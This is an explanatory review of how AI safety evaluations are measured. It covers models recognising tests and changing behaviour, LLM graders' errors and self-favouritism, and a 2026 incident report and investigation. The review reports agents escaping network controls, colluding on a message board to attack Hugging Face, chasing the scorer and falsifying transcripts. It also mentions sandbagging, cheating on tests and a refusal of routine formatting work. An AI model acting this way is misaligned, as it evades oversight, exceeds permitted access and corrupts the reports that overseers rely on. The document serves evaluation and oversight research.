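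*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured test recognition across many more models. The benchmark is a project of the research programme LASR Labs, and two of its authors are from the institute. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five closed questions about it, such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

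The main result for each model is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of everything it reads, but if this raises all scores equally, the AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked. The 12 models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each commercial developer scored highest in its family.

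The choice of questions affects these scores. Li and colleagues selected the best questions for each model from a list of 20, because a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but did so about 90% of the time or more when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, because the tasks resemble real work but come from a test set. Whether a model appears to know that it is being tested can therefore depend on which sense of "test" the question uses.

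A second source of bias is the model that wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge how much real, non-test sessions written by the same six models looked like tests. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like, and which model wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. The effect remained after the judges replaced up to nine of the final messages with their own. This could be a problem for deployment simulation, which replaces only the last reply and so keeps the older model's style in the rest of the conversation. The problem is probably smaller when both models come from the same family, as OpenAI's did.

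Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly. A model could hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on the benchmark, and the researchers had no check for this.

### GPT-5.2 in tests, simulations and real use

Williams and colleagues compared conventional tests, simulated deployment and real conversations, all with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read finished transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work would be overseen.

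| Measure | Conventional tests | Simulated deployment | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | at most about 14% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says that the model is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | at most about 0.05% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | at most about 0.3% | 0.12% |

The middle column follows from the researchers' statement that all three simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. They found no reasoning about being evaluated in the capability tests, even though the detector also classified almost all of these as tests.

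The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real use came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The gap between 98.9% and 5.38% therefore partly reflects the difference between exam questions and ordinary conversation. Simulated deployment starts from real conversations, so comparing it with real use is a fairer test of the simulation.

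### Why silence doesn't show that a model is unaware

How often a model mentions being tested is a lower bound on how often it recognises a test. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has little opportunity to mention its suspicions. Li and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which such models mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested. Written reasoning can also be incomplete, as in the experiments with planted hints.

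Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated benchmark questions from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But on 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The internal signal also correlated only weakly with which questions led a model to mention testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the model's internal activity.

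The internal signal doesn't prove recognition either. The benchmark questions and the chat messages cover different subjects, so the signal may partly reflect those subjects. A model can also represent a distinction internally without using it. The study does show that mentions and internal signals aren't interchangeable measures.

Removing the runs that mention a test therefore won't solve the problem. In the earlier example, the model recognises 800 of 1,000 test runs as tests. If 200 of those runs mention the test and a researcher removes them, the remaining runs are 600 recognised ones, with 6 cases of misbehaviour, and 200 unrecognised ones, with 12. The misbehaviour rate is then 18/800, or 2.25%, which is hardly closer to the 5.75% in real use.

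Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate of reasoning that mentions an evaluation fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may only write down its suspicions less often. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. If the model had recognised the tests just as often but not mentioned them, the evaluator might have published equally unreliable results.

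### Artificial scenarios also differ in content

Comparing misbehaviour in the runs that a model recognised as tests with misbehaviour in the rest may not isolate the effect of recognition. Scenarios that look artificial also tend to differ from others in content, which may affect behaviour directly.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, half use a dramatic scenario and half a mundane one. The model misbehaves in 8% of the dramatic runs and 1% of the mundane ones, whether or not it recognises the test. It recognises 90% of the dramatic runs as tests and 10% of the mundane ones. The 500 recognised runs will then contain about 36.5 cases of misbehaviour (7.3%), and the other 500 about 8.5 (1.7%). Misbehaviour is about four times as common in the recognised runs only because most of them use the dramatic scenario.

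In the case study, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often when the research concerned topics such as self-preservation than when it concerned ordinary goals such as better mathematics. They also mentioned tests more often in the sensitive scenarios. The reasons they gave for refusing usually concerned the research itself, although these two patterns alone could suggest that they refused because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 also refused during real work on the project, when a researcher asked for help formatting descriptions of the scenarios. Two such incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that the content was enough to cause a refusal.

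The same confound affects measures of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on transcripts of chats and benchmarks. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. The researchers then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. On these prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because it had been classifying almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

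### How much behaviour changes

A cleaner experiment keeps the request the same and changes only what the model reads about its situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request came after one of five notes. The plainest note described the model only as a helpful assistant, and the most explicit added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

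The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and by 10.6 points in English. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.9 points. Some of the increase may come from a general effect of being monitored, so two of the other notes said that responses were logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by an AI safety team. Refusals of harmful requests were 4.6 points higher with the safety-team note than with the product-improvement note (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7), and the difference was positive in all 24 combinations of model and language.

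The note told these models they were being tested, so they didn't have to recognise it themselves. They may also have read the note as an instruction to be careful. If recognising a test had the same effect as the note, the recognition rates of 80% and 5% in the earlier example would make a test overstate the refusal rate for harmful requests by about 10 percentage points. A model that only suspects a test might change its behaviour much less.

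Nayan and colleagues found smaller average effects, which may not be specific to tests. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because these opposite statements lowered compliance by similar amounts, most of the reduction may come from any reminder that the answer matters.

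The effect varied much more between models than the averages suggest. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30.1 points, but only 21 of the 140 changes, each for one model with one introduction, were statistically significant. In a separate experiment with one small DeepSeek model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, describing a task as hypothetical rather than real reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Garg and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sheshadri, Hughes and colleagues, in which the gap in compliance exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models.

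Evaluators would benefit if a model's ability to recognise tests predicted how much its behaviour would change. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. The ability to recognise test transcripts had little correlation with the internal signal (−0.11) or with recognition after controlling for format (−0.18). With about 35 models, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3, but measures of a single ability should correlate much more strongly than that.

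Contrary to the usual worry, models that were better at recognising tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the introduction changed. This was the only significant correlation, and it was strong (−0.79). Model size doesn't explain it, since controlling for size left the correlation at −0.77. Ranking models by how well they recognise tests could therefore mislead readers about which models' test results are biased.

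None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, and Garg and colleagues switched off reasoning in models that offered it. Williams and colleagues used monitors to check whether GPT-5.2's reasoning about being evaluated had influenced its decisions. The monitors flagged such influence more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. This is some evidence of an effect, but it depends on the model's written reasoning being complete, and the two settings also differ in content.

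### The bias can run either way

The usual concern is that models behave better in tests, as the models in Garg's experiment did. But a model that recognises a simulation may conclude that its actions have no consequences and behave worse. If the misbehaviour rates in the first example are swapped, so that the model misbehaves in 6% of the runs it recognises and 1% of the others, the test will show a rate of 5% when the rate in real use is 1.25%.

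Tests of ability can also understate or overstate what a model can do. Li and colleagues explain that a model may deliberately underperform to appear less capable, or use its knowledge that it is being tested to cheat and score higher than it should.

Nayan and colleagues found an effect in the less expected direction when they altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B while it responded to 200 harmful requests. Pushing the activity towards "evaluation" made the model comply more often, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it comply less often, a shift of 7.5 percentage points. Random changes had no such effect. The experiment used a single small model, and altering its activity isn't the same as letting it notice a test. Still, the result is evidence against the researchers' own description of test scores as an optimistic bound on safety, at least as a general rule.

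### Reactivity in people

The equivalent problem in research on people is called reactivity, which means that people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. The best-known example is the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory near Chicago whose workers supposedly became more productive because researchers were paying attention to them. Reactivity can improve or worsen performance, since an employee may work harder while an observer is in the room or make more mistakes out of nervousness.

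Some remedies for reactivity don't work on AI models. People may return to their usual habits after being observed for a few days, but a model that starts each run afresh never gets used to being tested. A model's training data may also describe common tests, whereas few participants in a study have seen its script beforehand.

Other remedies work better with models than with people. A researcher can give a model the same request with and without a clue that it is being tested, because the model doesn't remember the first version when it sees the second. A person would probably notice the change and guess the purpose of the study. Logs of real use come closest to unobtrusive observation, but developers can't collect them until the model is in use.

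## Grading safety tests with other models

In many of the studies above, a language model decided whether a reply was unsafe or dishonest. Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. The grader's mistakes then affect the published rate of unsafe or dishonest replies.

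Messing studied this problem in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the research. Messing's framework, total evaluation error, adapts total survey error to tests of AI systems. It estimates how much a score would have changed if the evaluator had made other reasonable choices.

### From test prompt to verdict

A safety score depends on the test prompt, the model's reply, the wording of the grading instructions and the grader. Messing took 36 AILuminate prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected replies from four models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three refusals left 141 prompt-reply pairs.

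A crossed design combines every option at one stage with every option at the others. Three graders judged all 141 items under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings, repeating each combination eight times. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

Crossing, in which every grader judges the same replies, makes it possible to separate the sources of variation. If one grader marks fewer replies safe than another, it is stricter. Two graders can also be equally strict but mark different replies unsafe. If a grader changes its verdict on the same reply under the same instructions, the variation is random. If each grader had read different replies, it would have been impossible to tell a strict grader from one that happened to get worse replies.

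The design includes only one reply from each model to each prompt, so it can't show how much the score would change if the models answered again.

Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, the variance of the average score for N items, M graders, V wordings and R repeats is

A/N + B/M + C/V + D/(N × M) + E/(N × M × V × R)

| Term | Source of variation | More items | More graders | More repeats |
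|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Differences between items | Shrinks | No effect | No effect |
| B | Differences in graders' strictness | No effect | Shrinks | No effect |
| C | Wording of the instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| D | Graders disagreeing on particular items | Shrinks | Shrinks | No effect |
| E | Random variation between repeats | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Repeats are cheap and easy to run, but they reduce only the last term.

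### Where the variance came from

The graders were unanimous on most items, and about 94% of replies counted as safe. Much of the variance came from borderline cases, in which graders disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice of grader, 16.7% to graders disagreeing on particular items, and under 0.5% to the wording of the instructions. Refining the instructions would therefore have improved precision very little, though the study tested only five wordings, and a very different one might have had a larger effect.

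The paper's April 2026 version divides the variance differently, attributing 43.9% to graders disagreeing on particular items and 4% to wording. Both versions could be right if the April figures describe single verdicts and the current ones describe the average score. Averaging over 141 items partly cancels out these disagreements, but a strict grader still lowers the whole score. The April version recommends adding items first, while the current one recommends adding graders first.

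The exact percentages deserve little weight in either case. Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders differ in general. The percentages also depend on the statistical model, and the April version's 44% rises to 87% under a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes.

Conventional standard errors were 53–70% too small across the safety application and one in which models rated ideology, so correct confidence intervals would have been roughly two to three times as wide.

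On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, by contrast, differences between questions were the largest source of variance, at 43.4%, while wording contributed 0.5%. MMLU has an answer key, so grader disagreement adds no variance. Messing found that using a fixed budget for more questions first, and then for more wordings, halved the typical error compared with using a single wording.

The measured effect of wording is small, but it depends on which wordings are included. Messing excluded one that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording to 70%.

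Other studies also find that the main source of variance depends on the test. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in graders' strictness accounted for over 94% of the variance in scores on a chat benchmark at the default settings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score replies to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance was noise between repeats. Repeated grading would considerably reduce the effect of that noise but do almost nothing about differences in strictness.

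### What extra graders bought

Messing used the variance estimates to project the precision of 360 possible designs for AILuminate. Using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. This would cost nine times as much, but still only about 30 cents for 141 items, judging by the price of the full experiment. The full design, with five wordings, three graders and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much as the simplest one but reduces the standard error by only another 3%.

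These projections use the same data as the variance estimates, so they would be wrong if the three graders are not representative of the range of possible graders.

### Why a larger test can be less trustworthy

A conventional standard error accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of grader. Suppose graders' strictness has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an evaluator picks one grader at random. If 94% of replies are safe, the item scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points.

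| Items | Conventional standard error | Actual standard error | 95% intervals that contain the average over all graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points | 73% |
| 14,100 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | 10% |

The larger test gives a slightly better estimate, but its interval is far too narrow. As the test grows, the interval narrows around the score that this one grader would give, which may be several points from the average over graders.

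Messing observed the same effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. The test was whether intervals computed with one grader and one wording contained the average over three graders and five wordings. The intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 comparisons, but for 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time. This checks whether the intervals allow for the choice of grader, not whether the graders are right.

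Developers can also exploit unmeasured variation by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that found Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launching the model. Messing projects that, with about 3,500 votes per model, testing 27 variants would gain a developer 10 rating points under human voting, 41 with one grader and one wording, and 7 with three graders and five wordings. More votes reduce the noise in human voting but can't remove the quirks of a single grader.

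### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Repeated runs can create the same false precision. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, publishes intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

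The published intervals may be right for those 89 tasks in that harness. In NIST's terms, they describe benchmark accuracy but not generalized accuracy, whose estimate also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

For estimating generalized accuracy, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report known as NIST AI 800-3, recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, such a model is

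log(p / (1 − p)) = capability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. They applied the method to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The gain comes from extra assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them. The estimated difficulties are also useful for finding faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they had little relation to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

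Generalized accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark, which may not resemble what users ask. For AILuminate, it would describe the model's replies to other hazard prompts of the same kind, not the share of unsafe replies in everyday use. It also doesn't correct for a grader that mislabels replies.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Variance measures disagreement, so a mistake that every grader makes every time adds nothing to it. To find such mistakes, an evaluator needs more trustworthy labels, usually from people. Two quantities then describe the grader:

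- **Sensitivity** is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe.
- **Specificity** is the share of safe replies that it labels safe.

The grader's observed rate of unsafe replies combines correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

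true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 0.1% of a model's replies are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. Among 100,000 replies, it will catch 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 500 of the 99,900 safe ones. The observed rate is 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate. The correction recovers the truth:

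(0.0058 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.001

The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high below a threshold and too low above it:

threshold = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

This grader overstates the rate of unsafe replies when the true rate is below about 2.4% and understates it above that. If 10% of replies were unsafe, it would report only about 8.5%.

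When failures are rare, the evaluator must know the grader's specificity very precisely for the correction to work. If the specificity were really 99.4% but the evaluator used 99.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the specificity were really 99.6%, the corrected rate would be negative. To measure a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 19,000 safe replies.

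Real validation samples can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. The grader correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, the estimated false-alarm rate. This rule is reasonable for a quantity that is often large, but in a safety test it could hide a rare failure.

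Human labels may also be more useful on their own than for calibrating a grader. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of a fixed number of human labels on Chatbot Arena data. Estimating the score directly from the labels gave lower variance than calibrating any of the seven graders they tried. On an easier benchmark, calibrating a grader was better.

The correction has the advantage of remaining valid when the share of failures differs between the validation sample and the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Safety evaluators can therefore deliberately include many unsafe replies in the validation sample.

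### When error rates differ between models

Sensitivity and specificity may not stay the same from one tested model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and a measure of grader quality:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies calibration errors. In one comparison, calibrating on a single model and applying the result to both gave a negative difference in accuracy, with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

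One reason for unequal error rates is that graders may favour their own replies. Suppose a grader and another model each give unsafe replies 1% of the time. The grader has a specificity of 99.5% for both, but detects 80% of the other model's unsafe replies and only 60% of its own. If the evaluator assumes 80% for both, the corrected rates will be 1% for the other model and 0.75% for the grader, even though their true rates are equal.

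Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for favouritism with requirements that software can check, such as a ban on commas or passing a unit test. They measured how often a grader wrongly passed failed replies:

favouritism ratio = (false-pass rate for its own replies) / (false-pass rate for unrelated models' replies)

In the coding test, most graders had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. In the test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 graders had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

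On HealthBench, a medical benchmark without an answer key, favouritism shifted scores by up to 10 points compared with a panel of five graders. Llama 4 Maverick, however, had a ratio of 0.71, which means it graded its own replies more harshly.

Hiding the author's name seems to help very little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders ranked it. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. A grader may prefer familiar content or style without recognising who wrote it.

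Some apparent favouritism comes from a lack of ability. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. To test for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader still preferred the wrong answer just as often, favouritism couldn't be the cause. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

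The models in those reproductions were mostly older than the ones Pombal and colleagues tested, and some favouritism remained. Pombal and colleagues also report that their results hold after controlling for difficulty. So the evidence supports a real bias, but a smaller one than early studies suggested. A grader that misses its own failures has lower sensitivity whether it favours itself or can't recognise the failures, so the cause makes no difference to the corrected rate. Messing's framework doesn't measure such interactions between the tested model and the grader.

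### Graders that agree and are wrong

A grader can also make the same mistakes as a model from another company. If both lack the information that two household chemicals are dangerous together, the model may recommend mixing them and the grader will rate the reply as safe.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time; if they had guessed, they would have done so a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers.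 Models more accurate than the grader lost points when they were right and the grader was wrong.

Adding graders therefore helps less than the variance formula suggests. For k graders whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent graders that would provide the same information is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader.

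Some of this correlation may come from hard or ambiguous items, since Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found items where all 32 of its graders contradicted the human label, and it warns that differences in difficulty can produce such clusters. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7–14% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, but he measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so the estimate misses items that are easy for people but hard for models.

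*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated among graders from different companies as among graders from the same company. Panels can still reduce favouritism, as Pombal and colleagues found, because most members aren't biased toward any one reply, but they can't correct a mistake that most members make.

Disagreement between graders helps to locate errors. In a separate test, Messing compared three graders with nine human raters on 50 texts about political institutions, and the graders were less accurate on items where their verdicts varied more (r = −0.68). But in Kohli's main dataset, all nine graders gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. Having people check only the disputed items would save time but miss all 29 errors, so people also need to read a random sample of the unanimous ones. The same applies when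 AI analysts agree on a conclusion after reading the records of an incident.

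## Reading 1,300 transcripts after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another made contact on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

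The two counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. AI agents did most of the reading.

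### What a score leaves out

A test score would have shown almost nothing about the incident, because an agent that attacks another company and then fails its assigned task gets the same zero as one that fails after an honest attempt.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators have to study transcripts of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. People tend to conclude from a high score that an agent is capable, will be useful in practice and is safe to deploy, and transcripts can undermine all three conclusions. For example, some agents found a benchmark's answers online. About half of the programs that passed one coding test were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. Customer service agents sometimes refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

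Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or an official answer that contradicted the policy. The benchmark's strict score is the probability of solving a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on those tasks.

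One would expect that from broken tasks, but the search for faults also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was less likely to find faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't. The researchers checked the tasks by hand, so most of the 25 are probably faulty, but the 40% may still be somewhat too high.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

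### Two ways of choosing transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the investigators could not study them all. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for contact with the message board between 7 and 13 July. The two sets overlap, so the total is about 1,300.

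The first set was selected on the outcome, since transcripts were included because they showed signs of the behaviour under investigation. The second was selected on contact with the board, so it also includes agents that read the board but did not take part in the attack.

| Question | First set (about 285) | Second set (1,196) |
|---|---|---|
| How did participants reason? | Yes, for those the search found | Yes |
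| What share of agents on the board joined the attack? | No | Yes |
| What share of all agents would have joined? | No | No |

A sample of participants can be misleading even about their motives. AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, the software that would mark their work. (The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.) It is tempting to conclude that this interest made agents join, but the probability that an interested agent joins is

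P(join | interest) = P(interest | join) × P(join) / P(interest)

Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 700 of them (3.5%) joined. If half of the agents were interested in the scorer, about 7% of the interested agents joined. If 5% were interested, about 68% of those joined. Interest in the scorer would be a poor warning sign in the first case and a good one in the second, but a sample of agents that joined would look the same in both.

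The second set does allow a participation rate to be calculated, but the rate depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined. The larger group may include agents that had stopped running before the attack.

Neither percentage applies to the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Many of the agents that found the board had tasks that faults in the benchmark had made impossible to solve as intended, and were already looking for other ways to pass. Agents with solvable tasks might have behaved differently. Dividing 700 by the number launched gives a few per cent at most, but this counts every agent that never found the board as having declined to join. To find out what share would join, a researcher would have to put a random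 sample of agents in the same situation.

The agents also read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. The 1,200 transcripts count as a single observation for estimating how often a group of agents would do something like this, however much they reveal about this incident.

### What changed with the wider sample

According to the report's timeline, the investigators wrote after their first visit that they could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they understood much better how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. They also warned that they could be missing important events, because their transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity.

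They based this warning on a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. They could find the author of only three of the 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then drew a larger sample and traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the first set of transcripts probably contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

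Three out of 15 is a very imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 48%, while 25% of 300 gives an interval from about 20% to 30%. But sampling error doesn't explain why the first search found three authors and the second found six, because both searches covered the same 15 messages. The first search missed at least half of the authors it could have found.

With the wider set, the investigators could tell who had written and read almost any message. They learned that a recurring term on the board, which they had taken for a project phase, was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. They could also follow large joint projects from beginning to end, and they discovered that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

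The new findings came partly from the additional transcripts, but the investigators also had more time and ran a more specific search. An earlier search for deception had not picked up the falsified entries. After looking further into its results, the investigators added a search for tampering.

### Tracing messages to their authors

To check how complete the final dataset was, the investigators drew another 100 messages at random from everything posted between 7 and 13 July except files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the exact action that had produced each message. It found the action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only an agent that had probably written the message, and it could not identify an author for the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts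 captured a bit over 90% of it.

The two percentages differ because a transcript can be in the dataset and still have gaps. Omitting an agent entirely is a coverage error, while a gap in an agent's transcript is closer to a skipped question in a survey.

This is sound survey practice because the messages came from a separate record. Counting the transcripts, or checking that they all match the search, could not have shown what the search missed. Census offices do something similar when they survey some areas again and check how many of the people they find are in the census. The sample was also random, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. With one author missing out of 100, the 95% interval for the share of messages whose authors are in the dataset is about 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. For the share of activity captured,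 93 out of 100 gives an interval of about 86% to 97%.

However, the check measures the share of messages, not agents, so it gives more weight to agents that posted a lot, much as OpenAI's deployment simulation gave more weight to long conversations. If the dataset lacked 300 agents that had each posted once, a fifth of the agents would be missing, but their posts would make up less than 0.5% of the roughly 63,000 messages, and a sample of 100 messages would probably include none of them. Agents that only read the board could not appear in the sample.

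The check also can't detect activity outside the board. Agents communicated in a few other places, and some activity may have left no message anywhere. OpenAI estimates that the board accounted for at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully.

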